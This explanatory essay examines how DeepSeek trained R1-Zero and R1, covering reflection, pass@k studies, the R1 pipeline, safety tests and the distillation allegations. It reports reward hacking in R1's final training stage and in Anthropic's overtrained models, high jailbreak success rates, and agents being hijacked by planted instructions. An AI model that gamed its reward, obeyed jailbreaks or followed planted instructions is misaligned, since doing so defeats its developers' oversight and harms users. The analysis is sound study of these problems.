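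Most of the improvement came on hard problems. On MATH, accuracy at the three easiest of the five difficulty levels reached 90–95% early in training and stayed there. At the hardest level it rose from about 55% to 90%.

### The "aha moment" and the growth in length

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nothing in the reward asked for length. DeepSeek's preprint described this as the model learning on its own to spend more time thinking. It also reported an "aha moment", based on one worked problem. A partly trained version of R1-Zero had to find the sum of the real solutions of

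$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$$

The model squared the equation twice and got a fourth-degree equation in $x$. Then it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It started again from the original equation. The researchers took this as evidence that the model was learning to rethink its approach.

The excerpt is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. A good second thought here would be to treat the fourth-degree equation as a quadratic in $a$, because it then factors neatly:

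$$(a - x^2 - x - 1)(a - x^2 + x) = 0$$

The model instead squared both sides again, and the printed text stops before any answer. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek later cut back on descriptions that made the model sound human, in response to the paper's referees.

The revised paper adds counts of reflective words over the whole training run. Three people chose ten words that might signal reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", as well as everyday words like "but" and "however". Their count rose five- to sevenfold during training. DeepSeek doesn't mention adjusting for the length of the answers. When Liu and colleagues compared R1-Zero with its base model, R1-Zero's answers to MATH problems were about eight times as long. The reflective words may therefore have become no more common per thousand words of text.

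R1-Zero's use of the word "wait" is harder to explain by answer length alone. The model hardly used the word early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it far more after step 8,000. This last increase looks spontaneous, but it coincided with a change the developers made. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and average length jumped.

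### Reflection in the base model

Liu and colleagues ran V3's base model and found a fair amount of self-reflection in its answers, which is evidence that R1-Zero's training did not create the behavior. They searched the answers for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer really reconsidered something, and counted only the cases on which both methods agreed. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, the base model wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first $n$ rows.

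Training made R1-Zero reflect more often than its base model, but it is less clear whether reflection helped. Liu and colleagues took the questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, collected 100 answers to each, and compared the answers with and without reflection. For nearly half the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. This may understate the value of reflection, because a model may be more likely to reflect when its first attempt is going badly. Reflection may also have helped the model find better solutions during training, which the comparison doesn't measure.

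The reflection in the base model fits DeepSeek's statement about how much reasoning text V3 was trained on. That statement also appears in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the paper. R1-Zero's post-training used no human demonstrations, but the base model's 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text included many.

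Liu and colleagues showed how much the pretraining text matters by applying the same kind of reinforcement learning to three versions of a small Llama model. The first was the original, the second was further trained on mathematical text, and the third was trained on that text and then on mathematics questions joined to their answers. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Before | After |
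|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| + mathematical text | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| + questions with answers | 0.1% | 20.7% |

The third version had the lowest score before reinforcement learning and the highest score after it, so a base model's initial score is a poor guide to its existing ability. The prompt can also mask ability. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model averaged 7.9% with R1-Zero's prompt but 33.1% with no prompt at all. Reinforcement learning brought it to about 40% in both cases, a gain of about 32 points with the prompt and 7 without it. Many attempts to reproduce R1-Zero used Qwen models, so some of their gains may be recovery of an ability that the prompt had suppressed. This concern applies less to R1-Zero itself, because the prompt helped V3's base model to answer.

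### Counting what a model can solve

Reflective phrases are only a sign of reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested ability more directly by asking whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model can't. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is

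$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2%. Training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero, so the average score rises from 6% to 45%.

| Attempts | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 32 | 72% | 50% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama base models with versions trained by GRPO on mathematics problems. They repeatedly found that the trained versions did far better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. The DAPO model started with a lead of nearly 30 points and also lost it as the number of attempts grew.

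With so many attempts, a model might reach a right answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that the models solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses mattered more on AIME 2024, where the base model had sound solutions for five of the six hard problems that the researchers could judge. Programming tests gave a similar overall result, and a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

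Yue and colleagues also found that the base models assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. They conclude that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce. Shao and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion about DeepSeekMath in February 2024, so DeepSeek's researchers had good reason to expect this objection. The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues tried six, including PPO, GRPO and leave-one-out REINFORCE, and all left a similar gap between the trained model's score with one attempt and the base model's score with 256.

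This kind of efficiency is still valuable. A model that is right 78% of the time is more useful than one that produces a single correct answer among many wrong ones, because someone who gets 256 different answers to a hard problem usually can't tell which is right. Voting helps only if the right answer is common. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't write long chains of thought, solved 9.3% of AIME 2024 with single answers and only 13.4% by a vote among 64.

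The experiments also involved much less training than R1-Zero's. Most of the mathematics models were trained only on GSM8K and MATH, and none of the experiments compared R1-Zero with V3's base model. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods and suggest that longer training and better exploration might change the result.

### Can training go beyond the base model?

Later research supports that suggestion. In *ProRL*, published in May 2025, Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. Like DeepSeek, they periodically replaced the reference model. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum, usually one that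 moves from easier problems to harder ones, can also take a model beyond what its base model can do.

Another 2025 paper, *Rewarding the Unlikely*, found one cause of the narrowing in GRPO itself. In experiments on formal proofs, GRPO reinforced correct answers that were already likely and neglected rare ones. A bonus for rare correct answers let the trained model solve more problems when it had many attempts. The limit Yue and colleagues observed may therefore come partly from how developers set up the training.

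The difference between selecting an ability and creating one is also less sharp than the debate implies. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. Its chance of getting all 20 right is about one in a million, so even 1,024 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on easier problems raises the chance for each step to 90%, the chance for the whole solution rises to 12%. The base model could already do every step, but the trained model can solve a problem that the base model would almost never have solved. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution given enough attempts, but their test is informative because it uses numbers of attempts that are practical to run.

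The evidence suggests that R1-Zero's training did not create self-reflection, and that most of the components it used probably came from the base model. But the training made the model combine them reliably enough to solve most of the problems in a competition where the base model failed on most. Determining how many of those problems the base model could not solve would require giving it several hundred attempts at each one.

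### AlphaZero and the failed tree search

Leaving out human examples has a precedent in DeepMind's game-playing programs. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learnt to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, learnt from self-play alone. In a test on Go, a network trained by self-play was worse at predicting human moves than one trained on human games, but it was the stronger player. DeepSeek makes a similar argument for skipping supervised fine-tuning, and the name R1-Zero suggests the comparison.

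AlphaZero, though, began with random moves, so its skill at chess or Go had to come from reinforcement learning, whereas R1-Zero began with a model pretrained on a large part of the internet. Yue and colleagues' criticism therefore applies to language models but couldn't apply to AlphaZero. AlphaZero also faced opponents that grew stronger as it did, while R1-Zero worked through a fixed set of questions and learnt nothing from those it always got right.

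DeepSeek also tried AlphaZero's search method, Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. The researchers had the model divide its reasoning into marked steps and used a value model to guide the search through them. They then trained both models on the solutions the search found, and repeated the process.

The search didn't scale up, for two reasons. First, there were too many possible sequences to explore. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, while V3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so three moves of chess give about 43,000 sequences and three tokens give about two quadrillion. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand from each point, but the search could then get stuck on a solution that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. Second, the search depended on the value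 model, which was hard to train well enough to judge unfinished reasoning. The researchers had given nearly the same reason for removing the value model from PPO.

DeepSeek found that tree search can improve answers when a good value model already exists, but it couldn't get the repeated improvement that had made AlphaGo strong. Like AlphaZero, R1-Zero learns without human examples, but it doesn't use tree search. When it switches approaches, it does so within a single stretch of text.

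### Dependence on the base model's size

In early experiments, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter base model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts base model, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves instead of reasoning better. The method worked with models of 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters (V3). DeepSeek concluded that researchers testing the method should use a sufficiently large model.

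Another experiment in the same paper complicates that advice. DeepSeek took Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from August 2024, and trained it with reinforcement learning for about 10,000 steps. It then scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek chose this model because it came out before o1, so its training data could not have included o1's reasoning. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can work without such text and that 7 billion parameters can be enough. Liu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, which started from a newer Qwen mathematics model, reached 43.3% on AIME 2024. Pretraining on mathematics seems to partly make up for a model's small size, as it did in the Llama experiment.

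Even where reinforcement learning worked on a smaller model, training the model to imitate a stronger reasoner was a better use of computing. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47% on AIME 2024. The same base model scored 72.6% after supervised fine-tuning alone, on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared for R1. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, could extend the range of problems a model could solve. Supervised fine-tuning therefore became valuable again once R1-Zero had produced reasoning worth imitating.

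## The R1 pipeline and its use of RLHF

R1-Zero was too hard to read and too poor at following instructions to be a product, so for R1 DeepSeek brought back most of what it had left out: fine-tuning on example answers, a reward model learnt from preferences, and people who checked the data. DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's base model in four stages, using R1-Zero only as a source of examples rather than training it further.

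| R1's stage | Closest step in InstructGPT | Kept, changed or new |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fine-tuning on thousands of reasoning examples | Fine-tuning on contractors' answers | Changed: R1-Zero wrote the first drafts |
| 2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning, with a reward for staying in one language | None | New |
| 3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | Fine-tuning on contractors' answers | Changed: models wrote most of the examples |
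| 4. Reinforcement learning with rules and two reward models | Reward model, then PPO | Kept in outline, but a model judged helpfulness and GRPO replaced PPO |

"New" here means only that InstructGPT had nothing like it, since rule-based rewards were not new to the field.

### The cold start

DeepSeek calls the first stage a *cold start*. It collected thousands of reasoning problems, had R1-Zero write several answers to each, and kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style. DeepSeek gave these rewrites to a language model as examples for rewriting more answers, and people checked the results. V3 translated any reasoning in the wrong language. It also wrote a full solution for the user, because R1-Zero's final text gave only the answer.

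InstructGPT's contractors wrote their examples from scratch, whereas R1's annotators edited text that already contained a correct solution. The problem-solving therefore came from reinforcement learning, and much of the style came from the annotators.

DeepSeek chose that style for commercial reasons. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided pronouns, but DeepSeek wanted R1 to write "I" because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this may lead users to trust the model more than they should. It attributes the vivid reasoning mainly to DeepSeek's own engineering and warns against reading it as a sign of human-like intelligence. R1's conversational, humanlike reasoning is therefore poor evidence of what reinforcement learning produces on its own.

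The examples had a large effect given how few there were. The cold-start model scored 59.0% on AIME 2024 without any reinforcement learning of its own, compared with 15.6% for V3's base model and 77.9% for R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributes the gap with R1-Zero to the small size of the dataset.

### A reward for staying in one language

The second stage repeated R1-Zero's training from this better starting point, with one addition. To stop the model from mixing English and Chinese, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of the chain of thought written in the target language:

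$$R_\text{language} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

The language reward is small, but it can have a large effect because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4% of the words in a correct answer are in the wrong language, the answer loses only 0.04, compared with 1 for a wrong result. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct and well formatted, three are entirely in the target language, and the fourth has a language reward of 0.96. The standard deviation is about 0.017, so the advantages are +0.58 for the first three answers and −1.73 for the fourth, the same as in a group with three correct answers and one wrong one. The language reward makes little difference when the answers differ in correctness. It has its full effect on questions the model has already mastered, from which the model would otherwise learn nothing.

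DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been through the same cold start. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages as training went on. With it, language consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read. The reward served a human preference, but DeepSeek could compute it by counting words, without a reward model.

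### Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples

DeepSeek started the third stage from V3's base model again, discarding the weights trained in the first two stages. Those stages contributed to R1 through text, since the second-stage model wrote most of the new training examples. DeepSeek selected these by rejection sampling, removing wrong answers and any examples with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code in the reasoning. When a simple rule couldn't check an answer, DeepSeek used V3 to compare it with a reference.

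| Type | Examples | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 |

The general examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. They made up 22% of the dataset but, because they were short, only about 6% of the text. DeepSeek took many of them from V3's fine-tuning data, which an earlier DeepSeek model had written and human annotators had checked. For some of these tasks, V3 added a chain of thought before the answer, and annotators verified the outputs. Simple messages such as "hello" got no chain of thought.

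The dataset is about 63 times as large as the one used in InstructGPT's first training step. A team of 40 contractors could hardly have written that much detailed reasoning, and in mathematics and code DeepSeek didn't need them to, because a program could pick out the correct answers.

V3 and R1 also depended on each other. V3's fine-tuning data included reasoning from an early internal version of R1, and DeepSeek then used the finished V3 to edit, grade and supply examples for the R1 it released. V3 therefore can't be treated as a model trained entirely without R1's methods.

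### Preference judgments from DeepSeek-V3

The last stage is the closest to RLHF. DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, then used both in reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek used V3 to compare answers for helpfulness, a task that contractors had done for InstructGPT. Given a question and two candidate answers, V3 wrote its own answer, compared the candidates with it, and judged how helpful, relevant and concise they were. It then chose one of five verdicts, ranging from the first answer being significantly better to the second being significantly better. DeepSeek collected four judgments of each pair and shuffled the order of the answers, because a model may favour an answer because of its position.

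DeepSeek averaged the four judgments and kept a pair only if the scores differed by more than 1. DeepSeek doesn't give the scale. If "slightly better" counts as 1 and "significantly better" as 2, four verdicts of "slightly better" would average exactly 1, and DeepSeek would discard the pair. It also kept preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to score long answers higher just for their length.

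This left 66,000 pairs, less than a third of the number in InstructGPT's rankings, and no person had to compare them.

V3 was a reasonable judge by the standards of the time. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers, DeepSeek measured its accuracy at 87.0%, or 89.6% by majority vote among six judgments. The best versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 86.7% and 88.7%. V3 was still wrong about one time in eight when judging once, and it passes on those errors. Majority voting can't remove a bias that V3 shows in every judgment.

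DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe" according to written guidelines. It doesn't say whether people or models applied the labels. The safety model scored one answer at a time instead of comparing two, and it assessed the chain of thought as well as the final text. The helpfulness model assessed only the final text, to interfere less with the reasoning.

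DeepSeek classified each general question as a matter of either helpfulness or safety and scored it only with the matching reward model. InstructGPT used a single reward model, and Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors put helpfulness first during training, even when a request might be harmful. R1's arrangement avoids that conflict between helpfulness and safety, but no score weighs one against the other, so a needless refusal of a safety question could earn the maximum score.

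### Only 400 steps

The final stage ran for 1,700 steps. For the first 1,300, R1 trained only on reasoning problems with rule-based rewards. The last 400 steps added general questions and the two reward models.

DeepSeek kept this part short because longer training led to reward hacking. In the run it documents, the helpfulness reward model's score kept rising while the trained model's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. This resembles Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation curve, but Codeforces tests programming rather than helpfulness, so the result doesn't show that the answers became less helpful.

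The decline in Codeforces scores could partly be what Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax", a loss of other abilities when a model is trained on human preferences. To limit it, they mixed next-token training into RLHF. DeepSeek instead mixed reasoning problems with general questions in the final stage, but doesn't report whether the run in which the scores fell used the same mixture.

The short schedule also limited how much R1 could learn from preferences. DeepSeek used 32 questions per step in the first reinforcement-learning stage and says it kept most settings for the second. If it kept this one, the last 400 steps covered at most 12,800 questions, about a sixth of the 78,000 general questions DeepSeek had prepared. Of those 78,000, 12,000 were about safety, and if they came up in proportion to their number, R1 trained on fewer than 2,000 of them. Most of its tendency to give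 helpful and harmless answers must then have come from fine-tuning, or from generalising well beyond a small sample.

### Constitutional AI and DPO

Having a model judge answers in place of people was not DeepSeek's idea. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, described how Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles, such as a request to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The method had two phases:

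1. A model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised its answers in the light of a randomly chosen principle, and revised them. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions.
2. A model compared pairs of answers according to the principles. The researchers trained a reward model on its choices and used that for reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek reports that it used the Constitutional AI approach to train V3 on questions with no checkable answer, with V3's own votes as the feedback, and that V3's results on subjective tests improved considerably. It built on the same pipeline for R1. R1's cold start also resembles the first phase of Constitutional AI, since a model rewrote another model's answers to meet certain standards and DeepSeek fine-tuned a base model on the result. However, the standards were about readability, and people checked the rewrites.

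R1 divides labeling between people and models differently from Anthropic's system. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 model-made comparisons for harmlessness. For R1, DeepSeek used a model's judgments for helpfulness, and the source of the safety labels is unknown. Anthropic wanted its principles to make the aims of training easy to inspect. DeepSeek published the instructions it gave V3 for judging helpfulness, but it adapted them from the prompt for Arena-Hard, a benchmark for chat models. They mention accuracy, relevance, concision and creativity, but not harm.

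The two companies also treated uncertain judgments differently. When Anthropic's judge reasoned step by step, it became overconfident, and a policy trained on its labels gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the judge's stated probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which reduced the influence of any single comparison. DeepSeek discarded close calls and trained on the clear ones. This removes noise but may also make the reward model more confident than the evidence warrants, and DeepSeek does not report testing the alternative.

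Anthropic also encountered reward hacking. When overtrained, its models responded too harshly to harmful requests or added stock phrases telling users they were valid and cared for. Anthropic's results, like OpenAI's experiments, gave DeepSeek a published warning about learned reward models of this kind.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler way to use preference data, called DPO, which trains the policy directly on pairs of answers. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the model, and needs no separate reward model. The policy also doesn't have to generate new answers during training, which saves a good deal of computing. DeepSeek had used DPO for the chat versions of its first general language model, DeepSeek LLM, in January 2024.

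When DeepSeek built R1, its training software still supported DPO, but it used GRPO in both reinforcement-learning stages. DPO saves computation by not generating new responses during training. That would have been a drawback in the reasoning stages, which worked because the model kept producing new attempts for a program to check. DeepSeek could have used DPO for the preference data, and it doesn't explain why it didn't. One advantage of GRPO is that it could use rewards from both rules and reward models in the same run.

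### What each stage contributed

DeepSeek tested the model after every stage. These are the scores beside those of R1-Zero:

| Test | R1-Zero | Cold start | First RL stage | 800,000 examples | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
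| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| Arena-Hard (preferred answers) | 53.6% | 77.0% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

The first reinforcement-learning stage raised the AIME score by 15 points and hardly changed how well the model followed instructions. Fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples then produced a model that scored 78.1% on AIME with no reinforcement learning of its own, slightly above the model that had generated the reasoning examples. R1 therefore had almost all of its mathematical ability before the final stage, and it gained that ability by imitating text that required reinforcement learning to produce.

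The final stage helped most on the two preference benchmarks, adding 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on Arena-Hard. DeepSeek calls its effect on mathematics and code marginal, which fits the AIME result but not the Codeforces rating, which rose 283 points. That gain probably came from the 1,300 steps of training on reasoning problems. DeepSeek doesn't publish scores from just before the switch to general questions, so the contribution of the last 400 steps can only be inferred.

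The gain on Arena-Hard calls for some caution. GPT-4 judges both preference tests, and V3 had labelled the training pairs using Arena-Hard's own prompt format, so R1's training was very similar to the test. Better evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. On 24 January 2025, R1 tied for first place there with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. This suggests that people liked R1's answers, but the ranking doesn't show which training stage was responsible.

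R1 never matched R1-Zero's scores on CNMO or GPQA. It trails by nine points on CNMO, the more trustworthy of the two mathematics tests. In discussing the cold start, DeepSeek says that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond what people would write, and R1's lower scores are consistent with that. Answer length could also explain the gap, because R1-Zero's later training allowed answers twice as long as R1's first reinforcement-learning stage did. DeepSeek ran no experiment to separate the two explanations.

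### Safety with and without the filter

OpenAI had developed RLHF partly to make models safer, with modest results at first. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3. On tasks where it had to rely on a given text, it made up facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, but it was no less biased than GPT-3. R1 kept the outline of the method and added a reward model for safety, yet it was less safe than V3 in DeepSeek's own tests.

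DeepSeek wrote 20 questions for each of 28 kinds of risk, in both Chinese and English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o sorted the answers into safe, unsafe and refused, and agreed with human reviewers on more than 95% of a sample. DeepSeek then combined its questions with 2,232 *jailbreak* templates, instructions designed to bypass a model's safety training.

| Model | Unsafe | Refused | Unsafe with jailbreak | Refused with jailbreak |
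|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |

The filter is a separate system that runs on DeepSeek's own service. It compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If a keyword matches, V3 reviews the conversation against 11 safety standards, and the service can withdraw the answer. Anyone who downloads R1's weights gets the model without the filter, and DeepSeek advises developers to build a similar filter. The figures for other companies' models include whatever filters those companies use, so the filtered row is the fairest comparison for R1 as a service.

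The unfiltered rows are better evidence about post-training, because V3 and R1 started from the same base. R1 gave unsafe answers more often than V3 to plain questions, and more than twice as often under a jailbreak. One reason may be that R1's reinforcement learning included few safety questions. Its training also rewarded persisting with whatever problem it got, which could make it more willing to work through a harmful request. DeepSeek's tests can't separate the effects of these two possible causes.

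Some of R1's harmful output appears in its reasoning. On HarmBench, a public test where higher scores are safer, unfiltered R1 scored 35.0% with its chain of thought visible to the judge and 58.0% with it hidden, compared with 67.0% for V3. Many of R1's failures involved copyright, such as writing out song lyrics, which most people would consider less serious than giving instructions for a weapon. The safety reward model took R1's reasoning as input during training, but the 23-point gap suggests that this had a limited effect.

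*DeepSeek-R1* describes the model's safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for plain questions and for DeepSeek's test in 50 languages, where unfiltered R1 scored 74.2% and GPT-4o 75.2%, but not for jailbreaks. The paper also praises R1's handling of questions about illegal activity, but that good performance is due to the filter, which reduced the rate of unsafe answers to those questions from 28.9% to 6.6%.

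The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, reached a similar result on jailbreaks when it tested R1, a later version called R1-0528, and DeepSeek-V3.1. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), R1-0528 was the most secure of the three, yet it complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. When acting as a user's agent in simulated tasks, R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert it.

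NIST published these results with a statement by the US Commerce Secretary that American AI "dominates", and the evaluation was part of a government plan to compete with China, so the results are worth checking against another source. DeepSeek's own figure of 85.9% for the original R1 confirms them. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service, so its results should be compared with DeepSeek's unfiltered ones. The comparison with American models is less even because OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, two of the models evaluated, and their results may include the effects of company filters.

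Chinese developers who release their weights can do better than this. In 2026 CAISI evaluated Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and found it potentially more resistant to jailbreaks and agent hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. GLM-5.2 still helped develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

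## OpenAI's o1 and the distillation allegations

DeepSeek may also have learnt from OpenAI in two ways that citations wouldn't reveal. First, OpenAI's o1 showed that training a language model to reason at length could make it much better at hard problems, and competitors could then aim for the same result. Second, DeepSeek could have trained its models on text that OpenAI's models generated. Following a competitor's example is normal, but OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to build competing models.

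### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which describes the method in general terms. OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to make good use of its chain of thought. The model learnt to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the current one wasn't working. OpenAI also published the model's reasoning on several problems, so outsiders could see what a long chain of thought looked like.

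Two charts in the announcement were probably more useful to competitors. They plotted o1's accuracy on AIME, one against the computing used for reinforcement learning and the other against the computing used to think about each problem. Accuracy rose smoothly in both, but the computing axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain required multiplying the amount of computing. Still, a company deciding whether to spend more on reinforcement learning now had evidence that the gains would continue.

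OpenAI left out most of what a developer would need to repeat the work. It didn't name the algorithm, describe the reward or the training questions, or say whether o1 had first been trained to imitate worked examples. It also hid o1's raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary written by the model. Its stated reasons for hiding the reasoning included "competitive advantage" and a wish to monitor it for signs of trouble.

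Outsiders had to guess at the rest of OpenAI's training method. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reported soon after the release that observers thought OpenAI had trained o1 on step-by-step reasoning written by people. R1-Zero's post-training used no such examples, so DeepSeek didn't get its method from that guess. OpenAI's announcement was equally compatible with process reward models and tree search, both of which DeepSeek tried and gave up. Competitors could learn from the announcement that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought worked, but not how to do it.

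### What DeepSeek took from o1's example

DeepSeek openly acknowledged o1 in the January 2025 preprint of *DeepSeek-R1*, which calls the o1 models "the first to introduce inference-time scaling" through longer chains of thought. Inference-time scaling means using more computation on each answer to improve it. DeepSeek's researchers added that no published method had yet matched o1's general reasoning, and they compared their own models mainly with o1.

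Before o1 came out, DeepSeek had published GRPO and combined it with a fully automatic reward, but it had not published reinforcement learning on answers as long as R1-Zero's. If o1 changed DeepSeek's plans, the change was most likely the move to longer answers. The R1 preprint appeared a little over four months after OpenAI announced o1, but DeepSeek hasn't said when it began training on long answers, so outsiders can't tell whether o1 prompted the work or encouraged work already under way.

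Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek in a post on X in late January 2025 on producing a reasoning model at o1's level. He said its paper showed that it had independently found some of the core ideas OpenAI had found on the way to o1. This is strong evidence, because Chen knew how OpenAI had trained o1 and had little reason to flatter a competitor. But he didn't name the ideas, and he said only "some," so DeepSeek may have missed or replaced others. His statement also concerns methods, and a company can work out a training method for itself and still use another company's text as data.

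DeepSeek treated the chain of thought differently from how OpenAI had said it treated o1's. OpenAI wrote that it could not train user preferences or policy compliance into o1's chain of thought, because monitoring would work only if the model could express its thoughts freely. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, had annotators rewrite early examples in a friendlier style, and included the reasoning in the input to its safety reward model. It also showed users the full reasoning.

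### OpenAI's allegations

OpenAI's allegation in January 2025 was about R1 itself. According to Scientific American, media reports that month said OpenAI's researchers believed DeepSeek had used their models' outputs to train R1. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft, which was also investigating, published records that would let others check how much text DeepSeek had obtained, which models it came from, or whether any of it was used to train R1.

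Because OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, an ordinary customer could collect only its answers and summaries. These are a poor substitute for the long chains of thought that distinguish R1, but developers could still use them to train other models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to further train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Distilling from o1 was thus possible before R1 came out. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

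OpenAI returned to the subject in a memo to the US House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting results from American models to train R1's successors. It said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" for getting around its defences. OpenAI had begun raising the issue privately shortly after R1's release, according to the same report.

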